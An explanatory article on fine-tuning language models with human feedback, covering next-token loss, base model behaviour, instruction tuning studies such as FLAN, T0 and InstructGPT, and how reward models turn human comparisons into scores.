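# Fine-tuning language models on human feedback: what it adds to next-word prediction

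## Why a next-word predictor does not simply answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers train the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT in two stages. They first train the model only to predict the next piece of text, using an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. They then train it on far less data until it reliably answers the people who write to it. This second stage uses human feedback. People write example answers or judge which of two answers is better, and the training moves the model towards what they wrote or chose. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

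The contribution of fine-tuning on human feedback depends on what training in next-word prediction leaves undone. A network can predict text extremely well and still respond badly to a plain question.

### What next-token training rewards

The pieces, called *tokens*, are words or parts of words. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built models with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and trained them on 400 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and online books (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021).

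During training the model receives a real document and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Only one of those probabilities counts: the one on the token that in fact came next. For a text of $T$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the *next-token loss* is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

the average of minus the logarithm of each of these probabilities. Say the text so far is "The capital of" and the next three tokens are "France", "is" and "Paris". If the model gave them probabilities of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.9, the three terms (in natural logarithms) are 3.00, 0.51 and 0.11, and the loss is their average, 1.20. Most of it comes from "France", since many other countries could have stood there. If further training raises that probability from 0.05 to 0.10, the loss falls to 0.97. Training consists of a very large number of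 small changes to the network's weights, its internal numbers, each of which lowers this average a little.

Suppose that token $i$ follows a certain context a fraction $q_i$ of the time in the training text, and that the model gives it probability $p_i$. The average loss in that context is $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$, which is smallest when $p_i = q_i$ for every token. The objective therefore trains the model to match how often each continuation occurs in the text. The loss has no term for whether a continuation is true, fulfills a request or helps a reader, and most of the problems below follow from that.

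A program generates text from the model by *sampling*. It draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats until it draws a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Each token changes the probabilities of all the later ones, so an odd choice in the first few words can affect the rest of the output.

A *base model* is a language model with this training and no other.

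### What a base model does with a question

A base model given the text "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then the same question for Italy. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook on post-training, uses this as its standard illustration. This is expected behaviour, because lists of quiz questions are common in text, and in such lists one question follows another. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives a different continuation for the same prompt. The base version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, may add "(2 points)", as if the question were on an exam paper.

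Newer base models still continue a request instead of answering it. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prompted three of them for a creative solution to the problem of Clara, a student who works part-time while carrying a full load of courses. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B continued with a line about enticing donors. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B produced a question about how Clara could decide what to do. Google's Gemma-3-12B produced marking instructions, with partial credit for good ideas that might not be perfect. Each of these is a reasonable next line in some document, but none offers Clara a solution.

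According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), a base model usually repeats the question, invents further questions, adds context around the question, or answers incoherently or unhelpfully. The RLHF Book describes a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, that rambles and repeats the prompt before any fine-tuning.

Base models also sometimes stop too late or too early. Cheng and colleagues sampled 10,000 outputs per model on each of four kinds of task, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. The base models reached the limit in 0.05% to 4.3% of cases. The fine-tuned versions never reached it in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, and did so in at most 0.12% of cases in the other two. The endless babbling popularly associated with base models was therefore rare, at least for these models. When a coding prompt ended with the marks that close a block of code,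 the base models often returned nothing, probably because those marks so often end a document. The researchers had to remove the marks by hand to get any code.

Base models also vary widely in how often they answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 bare mathematics questions. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, which the researchers suspect is because their training data included question-and-answer text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often.

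### Three gaps between likely text and a useful answer

Saying that base models "don't follow instructions" lumps together three different problems, which need different remedies.

**The kind of document.** A bare question does not reveal where it comes from. It could stand in a quiz, an exam, a forum thread or an encyclopedia of frequently asked questions, and the right continuation differs in each. Write $d$ for the kind of document. Then, by the ordinary rules of probability,

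$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_d p(d \mid \text{prompt})\; p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, d).$$

Some invented numbers show how much hangs on the first factor. Let the France question come from a quiz list with probability 0.5, an exam paper with 0.3 and a question-and-answer page with 0.2, and let an answer follow immediately with probability 0.05, 0.02 and 0.8 respectively. The chance of an answer is then about 19%. Now add a few words to the prompt that make the question-and-answer page 95% likely, and leave the rest as it was. The chance rises to about 76%, and the model knows nothing about France that it did not know before. (The network need not compute this sum in any explicit way. The sum only describes what good predictions must look like from outside.)

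*GPT-4*, OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the model, likewise says that the base model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions". Fine-tuning changes the model's default guess about what should follow a prompt, which is clearest when the new guess is wrong. When Cheng and colleagues gave fine-tuned models unfinished sentences to complete, the models sometimes commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted, instead of continuing the sentence as a base model would.

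Even when a prompt makes clear that an answer comes next, a base model may give a poor one. OpenAI says GPT-4's training text included both correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and both weak and strong reasoning. The training loss does not reward matching the strong examples more than the weak ones. If six in ten writers make the same mistake at a certain step, the best prediction gives that mistake a 60% probability. A base model therefore reproduces the whole range of writers that fit the context, so one sample may be excellent and the next poor. A good prompt can narrow that range towards experts, but Askell and colleagues worried that prompting may only ever get the model to imitate some blend of what its training text already contains. They also pointed out that a model imitating a helpful person might imply that it has that person's abilities, such as being able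 to book a flight.

**Truth.** Likely text and true text overlap a great deal, which is why next-token training teaches so many facts. They differ where many writers share a mistake. For example, CSET reports that GPT-3 sometimes claimed that cracking one's knuckles can lead to arthritis. Suppose 70% of the sentences on some subject repeat a myth and 30% give the truth. A model that predicts the myth with probability 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 at that point, while a model that puts 0.99 on the truth has an average loss of 3.23. Training would therefore push the truthful model strongly back towards the myth.

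Made-up sources arise a little differently. The program can easily predict the form of a citation, but often not the particular author and year. It still has to draw a token at each step, so it produces a correctly formatted reference with invented details.

The gaps overlap in practice. TruthfulQA's makers designed its questions to draw out common misconceptions and to make larger models do worse. Askell and colleagues found that putting a few examples from the test in the prompt raised scores far more than their general-purpose prompt did. At least some of the errors were therefore about the kind of document to continue, since the model could produce the true answer once the context made clear that true answers were wanted. This suggests that fine-tuning could reduce such errors, but it doesn't help with facts the model never learned.

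Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the language modeling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following the user's instructions helpfully and safely. They attributed several problems with language models to this mismatch, including invented facts, toxic text and ignored instructions. They also noted that making a model bigger does not automatically make it better at doing what the user intends. Greater size makes it better at predicting text like its training data.

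### The earlier workaround: write a document in which the answer comes next

A next-word predictor continues documents, so before fine-tuning on human feedback became routine, people prompted it with the beginning of a document whose natural continuation was the answer.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made this systematic with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, or parameters. In *few-shot prompting*, the user puts several solved examples before the real question. For the France question, the prompt could list three other countries with their capitals, followed by France and a blank. The researchers typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could take in at once. *One-shot* prompting uses a single example plus a description of the task, and *zero-shot* prompting uses only the description. The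 weights stay fixed in all three cases.

On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The examples helped, but GPT-3 achieved most of its score without them, so it is hard to attribute the gain to new knowledge about trivia. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognizes one it met in training. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the process as a form of pattern completion and adds that RLHF particularly improves zero-shot performance. This fits the account above, since a prompt without examples gives the model the least information about the kind of document it is continuing.

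A drawback of examples is that the user must write new ones for every kind of task. Askell and colleagues looked for one prompt that would work for all of them. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, between a person and an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. They placed this text before the real user's message. The most probable continuation was then the assistant's next reply, which the model wrote much as it would write the lines of any other character in a script.

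The prompt also solved the problem of stopping. Base models often go past the end of an answer and invent the next question. In this prompt, every turn by the person began with the label "Human:", so a model that had finished the assistant's reply would go on to write that label and then the person's next message. The researchers treated the label as the signal to stop.

The prompted models often avoided harmful behavior, even though none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of their tests with human judges because those models would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped in the right place. A prompt with only one conversation seemed to do worse than the full set. On two tests of Python programming, using models with extra training on code, the prompt made the small models perform worse but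 improved the performance of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

The long prompt filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens that the models could take in, and the computer had to process it with every request. The researchers therefore tried to move its effect into the weights, a procedure they called *context distillation*. They trained a copy of the model so that its predictions without the prompt matched the original's predictions with it. This differs from training on the 14 conversations. The researchers illustrated the difference with a list of the numbers 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt will predict 64 next, whereas a model trained on the list learns only that such lists occur and will not start its next text with 64. Distillation preserves the effect of having the text in the prompt. The distilled model came close to the prompted one, though judges still preferred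 the prompted model about 53% of the time.

Prompting a base model remained hard, even for specialists. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a 2023 report on the model's risks, compares two other versions of GPT-4 and omits the base model because expert testers had found it hard to use effectively. Even a good prompt can only select among continuations that are already likely under the base model, and it provides no way to indicate that one fluent, plausible answer is better than another.

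### The training steps that replaced it

Ouyang and colleagues described the training sequence that became the template for later assistants. They began with a base model, GPT-3, and hired about 40 people, called *labelers*, to write and judge answers.

1. *Example answers.* Labelers write good answers to a range of requests, and the base model trains on them with next-token prediction as before. The data has changed, and the formula has not. A request now belongs to a known kind of document, one in which a helpful reply follows (later systems mark the turns with fixed symbols, the *chat template*).
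2. *Comparisons.* The model produces several answers to the same request, and labelers say which they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these judgments to give any answer a single score. Here, for the first time, the training data says that one answer is better than another.
3. *Optimization.* The assistant model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. The developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the last two steps.

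## Training on example answers

Instruction tuning, or *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), continues training a base model on requests paired with good answers. It still uses next-token prediction, except that the training program puts each pair into a fixed format and counts the loss only on the answer.

### The format and the loss

A *chat template* is a rule that turns a conversation into a single sequence of tokens. It gives each message a role and surrounds it with markers, usually special tokens reserved for this purpose. The RLHF Book lists three traditional roles: the user, the assistant and the *system*. The system message holds background information, such as today's date, or instructions, such as to answer like a pirate.

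The table shows the formatted sequence, without a system message, for the question about France and the answer "The capital of France is Paris." The probabilities are invented but plausible for a base model that has never trained on the template.

| Tokens, in order | Counted in the loss? | Probability | Term in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| marker that opens the user's turn | no | | |
| What is the capital of France? | no | | |
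| marker that closes the user's turn | no | | |
| marker that opens the assistant's turn | no | | |
| The | yes | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| capital | yes | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| of | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| France | yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| is | yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Paris | yes | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| . | yes | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| marker that ends the assistant's turn | yes | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The loss is the average of the eight counted terms, 0.94. The opening word and the end-of-turn marker make up 82% of the total, while "Paris" contributes almost nothing because the model can already predict the capital of France. It mostly needs to learn to begin an answer at this point and then stop.

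In general, let $m_t$ be 1 if token $t$ belongs to an answer (including its end-of-turn marker) and 0 otherwise. The loss is then

$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t}.$$

Researchers use the term *loss masking* for calculating the training loss only on the answer. The model still takes the request as input, since every probability in the answer depends on it, but it isn't trained to predict what users write. In a longer conversation, some developers include only the assistant's last reply in the loss, and others include all of its replies.

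Masking the request is conventional but may not be the best choice. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Shi and colleagues in which training on both the request and the answer gave better results.

The end-of-turn marker solves the problem of when to stop, which Askell and colleagues had handled with the label "Human:". When someone uses the finished assistant, a program puts their message into the template, adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and samples tokens until the model produces the end-of-turn marker. In an exercise in the RLHF Book, readers fine-tune OLMo 2 1B and print its replies to the same prompts every 50 updates. At first the model rambles and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred updates, it answers concisely and stops.

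### Typical settings

The developer has to choose the *learning rate*, the *batch* size and the number of *epochs*, which together affect how much training changes the model. The learning rate scales each change to the weights. A batch is the set of examples that the program processes before each change, and an epoch is one pass through all the data.

The table compares three recipes, from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). The RLHF Book gives the batch size and pretraining rate for OLMo 2, and the range of tuning rates for Olmo 3.

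| Model | Peak learning rate in next-token training | Learning rate in instruction tuning | Batch in instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 256 examples |
| Olmo 3 7B | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | about 1 million tokens |
| Mellum2 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | about 8.4 million tokens |

Instruction tuning takes smaller steps than next-token training because the data is narrow and the starting model is already good. The RLHF Book recommends a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than in next-token training, though Olmo 3's is only about 4 to 6 times lower. The book attributes Olmo 3's smaller reduction partly to *packing*, which fits several examples into each training sequence. Each batch then contains more useful tokens, so its average gradient is less noisy and larger steps are safe.

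Developers find these values by trial. For OLMo 2, the research institute Ai2 tried three rates on the 7B model and five on each of the larger ones, settling on $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for 13B and $4 \times 10^{-6}$ for 32B. A bad choice can leave the model worse than before. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), researchers trained a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 384,000 examples and varied only the learning rate. The base model scored 27.0% on AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems. After training, it scored 26.4% with a rate of $10^{-6}$, 13.6% with $10^{-5}$, 37.5% with $10^{-4}$, and 0.3% with $10^{-3}$. The best of these rates was five times Ai2's rate for OLMo 2 7B, so a value borrowed from another model may be badly wrong.

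Current open recipes use millions of examples. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 2,153,716 for its Instruct model and 2,932,239 for its Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Both models trained for two epochs. The Think examples are on average about ten times as long as the Instruct examples. According to the RLHF Book, about a million prompts are enough for excellent results, and returns diminish quickly beyond that. It adds that 10,000 human-written examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT's release, but large collections of synthetic answers (written by other language models) now work best on most tasks.

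### Public tasks phrased as instructions

Researchers first used instruction tuning to raise scores on standard language tests. GPT-3 had done much better when its prompt included solved examples. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* whether training could make the examples unnecessary.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" used 62 public datasets, for tasks such as translation, reading comprehension and judging the sentiment of a review, with ten instruction templates for each. One training example might ask for a French translation of "The dog runs." and give the French sentence as the answer. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a movie review instead of classifying one.

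The researchers wanted to test the model on kinds of task it had not trained on, which is a harder test than new questions of a familiar kind. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate model without any of that cluster's datasets. For example, the model they tested on *natural language inference*, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, had trained on no inference datasets. They also removed the paraphrase datasets from its training because paraphrase and inference are so similar.

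The base model had 137 billion parameters and had been trained on 2.49 trillion tokens. Instruction tuning ran for 30,000 updates of 8,192 tokens each, a total of about 246 million tokens, or 0.01% of the original training. The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had solved examples in its prompt. For this count, the researchers used separate development data to choose FLAN's best template for each dataset. On 10 datasets, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with them.

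Wei and colleagues tested whether the instructions themselves helped, or just the extra training on many tasks. They trained one version of the model on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the name of the dataset in front of each input. Both did substantially worse on held-out tasks than the version trained with natural instructions.

FLAN gained little on tasks where the prompt was already an unfinished sentence, beating its base model on only three of seven. Such a prompt already makes the task clear, so an instruction adds little.

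The tuning also made models with 8 billion or fewer parameters worse at unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity. But *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reported gains with a model of 3 billion parameters, so small size alone cannot explain the drop.

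Sanh and colleagues used a similar method with a different base model and more varied instructions. They put out an open call for prompts, and 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote them in whatever style they liked. One prompt for spotting duplicate questions is written as if by a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts. The researchers trained a single model, T0, and held out four kinds of task at once: language inference, deciding what a pronoun refers to, completing sentences, and telling apart the senses of a word.

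T0 had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, yet it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. When the researchers trained on an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset instead of one, the median score rose on 8 of the 11 datasets, and the gap between good and bad wordings narrowed on 7. GPT-3 seemed more sensitive to wording. On one inference dataset, its results were close to random guessing with nine of the ten wordings the researchers tried.

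The T0 paper suggests two possible causes for the difference from FLAN at small sizes: T0's more varied prompts, and a base model that was first trained to fill in missing words. The paper does not test their effects separately.

Sanh and colleagues declined to claim that such models learn to understand instructions. Kung and Peng (2023) tested whether they do in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* According to Hewitt and colleagues, Kung and Peng removed either the task description or the solved example from instructions that contained both, and found that performance fell less than expected. A higher score on an unseen task is therefore weak evidence that the model used every part of its instruction.

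### Example answers to real requests

Ouyang and colleagues had a different aim. They wanted their model, InstructGPT, to help people with the requests they actually sent to OpenAI.

InstructGPT's set of example answers had 12,725 training prompts, of which labelers wrote 11,295 and customers submitted 1,430. The labelers had to write so many because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the existing GPT-3 models. Some of the prompts overlapped. A labeler would write one instruction with several question-and-answer pairs, and the researchers would build several training examples from it by changing which pairs appeared in the prompt.

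The example answers were short, with a median length of 18 tokens for labelers' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Multiplying the average lengths by the counts gives about 620,000 tokens in total, including answers the researchers set aside for validation. That is far fewer than the 246 million tokens used to tune FLAN.

The researchers went through this small set 16 times. After the first epoch the *validation loss*, the loss on answers that the model had not trained on, began to get worse. Normally a developer would stop there, because rising validation loss is the standard sign of *overfitting*: the model is fitting peculiarities of its training examples. Yet human ratings of the model's answers kept improving with more epochs, as did the scores from the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore chose their final instruction-tuned models by reward-model score, which predicted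 human preferences better than validation loss did. (The versions that went on to reinforcement learning had only two epochs of this training, with 10% of ordinary pretraining text mixed in.)

Answers can improve while the loss gets worse, probably because the loss measures how much probability the model gives to one labeler's wording, whereas a rater judges the answer the model produces. Suppose a request has two equally good openings and labelers use each half the time. A model that gives each opening a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 at that point. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss rises to 1.20, but every answer still has a good opening. If the same training also makes the model less likely to ramble or ignore the request, raters will prefer the model with the worse loss.

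The researchers then compared their data with the public collections. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's data, did the same with T0's, and kept the version from each run that the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN-tuned model's 78% of the time, and to the T0-tuned model's 79% of the time.

These two figures overstate what the data alone contributed, because InstructGPT had also trained on comparisons. A fairer test uses the version of GPT-3 trained only on example answers, against which the FLAN-tuned model won 29.8% of the time and the T0-tuned model 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues call this "slightly worse", which seems too mild. The version trained on around 13,000 example answers clearly beat both models, though they had trained on around a million examples of a less suitable kind.

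Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. First, researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and questions with a fixed answer. Such tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard to make a public dataset as varied as real requests. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped, since the FLAN-tuned model's reward score leveled off after about 400,000 examples.

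The test favored InstructGPT, because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts (though from different customers) and many of the judges had also supplied training data. The FLAN-tuned model might well have won on a test of language inference. The result shows that tuning works best on requests like those the model will receive, and the RLHF Book recommends tuning on such requests.

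### Answers without requests

FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT were all trained on pairs of requests and answers. Hewitt and colleagues trained on answers alone to test whether the pairing teaches a model to follow instructions.

The researchers used LIMA, a collection of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. In *response tuning*, they kept the chat template and the answers but left the user's message empty, so the model was trained on good answers without the requests that prompted them. They then gave the model ordinary requests and had a language model judge its replies against those of a copy with normal instruction tuning. Equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

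| Training | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| answers without requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| grade-school mathematics only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| short Python programs only | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on answers alone achieved most of the effect. Hewitt and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Some answers begin by restating the request, which might have let the model work out how requests and answers pair up, but removing most of these restatements hardly changed the result. The template's wording didn't matter much either. Llama-2-7B still won 41.8% of the time when the letters A and B replaced the labels "user" and "assistant".

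So where does the link between request and answer come from? The researchers' explanation is that the base model already has it. They checked how often a model gives the right answer to a request a higher probability than an answer to some other, randomly chosen request:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}) > p(\text{other answer} \mid \text{request}).$$

The right answer was more probable than an answer to a different prompt 80.4% of the time for the base version of Llama-2-7B and 77.4% of the time after instruction tuning. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The test is fairly easy, since a recipe and a biography differ in almost every word, but the tuned models did no better on it. Both answers can have tiny probabilities in a base model, because some continuation that isn't an answer, such as another question, is far more likely. Response tuning makes answers in general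 more likely, and the right answer then comes out on top because the base model already ranked it above the other answers.

In the single-task experiments, a model trained only on poems could still write a passable account of how the US states got their names. The mathematics-trained model answered general requests too, although it tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data did. It fully adopted their style only on requests that closely resembled its training problems. The chess-trained model was the exception and answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves, which makes the beginning very easy to learn.

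The researchers also tried a method that required no training. They multiplied the base model's probabilities at each step by those of a tiny hand-written model and rescaled the result to sum to 1. The hand-written model had three rules: make the end-of-turn marker steadily more likely as the answer grows, penalize tokens that have already appeared, and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens. One of these tokens was "I", which they made much less likely because the base model often used it to start a refusal. Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of the time with all three rules and 10.4% without the rule about ending.

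A 24% win rate means losing about three comparisons in four, and many of the three-rule model's answers were coherent but not good. The baseline was also modest, a 7-billion-parameter model instruction-tuned on 1,000 examples. The base models' pretraining data may have included instruction data. OLMo-7B's developers did not intentionally include any, but nobody outside Meta can be sure about Llama-2-7B. Since normal instruction tuning won consistently, the experiments don't show that pairing requests with answers is useless, only that a model can start answering requests after training without such pairs.

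A developer who tunes a model for one narrow job should therefore not expect it to do only that job. Hewitt and colleagues advise testing such a model for safety as if it were a general chatbot.

### What imitation cannot teach

Instruction tuning makes a model more likely to give answers that somebody chose as good, but it never shows the model a bad answer.

At each position the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the example answer continues with token $k$, the loss at that position is $-\log p_k$, and its slope with respect to each score is

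$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = k],$$

where the last term is 1 for the example's token and 0 for all the others. Training moves each score against its slope. It therefore raises the score of the example's token and lowers every other score in proportion to that token's current probability. How bad the alternative would have been does not enter into it.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Paris", 0.3 to "the" (as in "the city of Paris") and 0.1 to "Lyon". If the next word in the example is "Paris", the update pushes "the" down three times as hard as "Lyon", even though "the" leads to a correct answer and "Lyon" is wrong. No single example shows the model that facts matter more than phrasing, though it may still learn this from enough varied examples.

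The loss also gives every counted token the same weight. In a 200-token answer about a medicine, one token might state the dose. Lowering the probability of the correct dose from 0.99 to 0.5 raises the average loss by 0.0034. Slightly worse predictions of the other 199 tokens would raise it as much, although most of those tokens are harmless choices of wording and a reader would care far more about the dose.

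During training, the model predicts each token of an answer from the tokens the labeler wrote before it, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. If it had an independent 1% chance of going wrong at each token, only 13% of its 200-token answers would be free of errors. At 0.1%, the share would be 82%. Real errors are not independent, and many do no harm. Recovering from a serious error is difficult, though, because the example answers contain few such errors and so rarely show how to notice and correct one. The base model's training text includes people correcting themselves, which probably helps, but it also includes many people defending their mistakes.

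Better examples only partly solve these problems. A labeler cannot demonstrate an answer they could not write themselves, and an example full of facts the model never learned may even teach it to make facts up. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the model trained on example answers alone about 73% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how much room imitation left for improvement.

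## Turning human comparisons into a score

Comparisons avoid two limits of imitation. A labeler who could never write a good sonnet can often tell which of two sonnets is better, so the feedback can cover skills the labeler couldn't demonstrate. Each comparison also includes a worse answer. If two answers are identical except that one names Paris and the other Lyon, only the city can explain the labeler's choice, so a model trained to predict that choice has to learn about the city.

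People also compare answers more consistently than they grade them. One person's 5 out of 7 may be another's 6, but the two can still agree on which answer is better. The advantage of judging answers over writing them has limits, since someone who can't write a proof may also miss an error in one.

### How OpenAI collected its comparisons

InstructGPT is the historical template for this kind of data collection. Ouyang and colleagues found their labelers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. For flagging and ranking, the researchers looked for people who agreed with them at least about 75% of the time.

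For each request, a labeler saw 4 to 9 answers, mostly from instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3. The labeler rated each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it gave harmful advice), and then ranked the whole set, with ties allowed. Customers submitted 26,584 of the 33,207 requests in the training set, and labelers wrote the rest.

A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for 4 answers and 36 for 9. The 33,207 rankings therefore contained between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties. Ranking is an efficient way to get comparisons, although the pairs from one ranking are far from independent.

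While collecting the training data, the researchers told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the reward model learned from judgments made with those priorities. For the final evaluation, they told labelers that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. They said the evaluation priorities were closer to what they cared about, but training on them would have required difficult decisions about which requests the model should refuse.

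Ouyang and colleagues also told labelers to reward *epistemic humility*, meaning honesty about uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. They suspect that their instruction was partly responsible.

### From rankings to a score

To build a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues replaced a language model's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number. The reward model takes in a request $x$ and a complete answer $y$ and outputs the score $r(x, y)$. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for assistants of every size, up to 175 billion parameters, because larger reward models took a lot of compute and were less stable in training.

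Labelers never supply the score itself, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952 and closely resembles the formula behind Elo ratings in chess. The probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

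The function $\sigma$, the *sigmoid*, turns any difference $d$ into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. With $y_w$ for the winning answer and $y_l$ for the losing one,

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first answer a score of 2 and the second a score of 1. It then predicts that the labeler will prefer the first with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. The loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ if the labeler prefers the first answer and $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$ if the labeler prefers the second.

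Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, each in proportion to $1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. In the example this is 0.27 if the labeler agrees with the model and 0.73 if not, so a disagreement changes the scores almost three times as much. The loser's score falls because a person judged it worse, which doesn't happen in imitation.

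Only differences between scores for answers to the same request are meaningful. If the reward model added 100 to every score, its predictions and losses would stay the same, because the 100 cancels in the subtraction. They would also stay the same if it added 100 only to the scores for one request's answers. Labelers never compared a poem with a recipe, so a poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a recipe that scores 1. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting all scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0. The size of a difference does matter. Doubling every score would change the prediction above from 73% to 88%.

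It is tempting to read a large difference as "much better", but the formula doesn't justify that. If a fraction $q$ of labelers prefer $A$, the average loss is smallest when

$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{q}{1 - q}.$$

A 73% majority corresponds to a score difference of about 1, and a 99% majority to a difference of 4.6. The difference measures how reliably people choose $A$ over $B$. A misspelled first word that nearly everyone notices can therefore lower an answer's score more than a wrong dose that most labelers overlook.

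The model also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If 73% of people prefer $A$ to $B$ and 73% prefer $B$ to $C$, the score differences add up to about 2, and the model must predict that 88% prefer $A$ to $C$. It cannot represent a group of labelers in which majorities prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, each answer appeared in up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together and averaging their losses. This also took much less computation, because the program could score each of 9 answers once and reuse the scores for all 36 pairs. They still trained for only one pass, because more passes quickly made the validation loss worse.

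### How well the score predicts people's choices

The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. To test whether a reward model could predict the choices of people outside its training data, the researchers split the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers in their training data.
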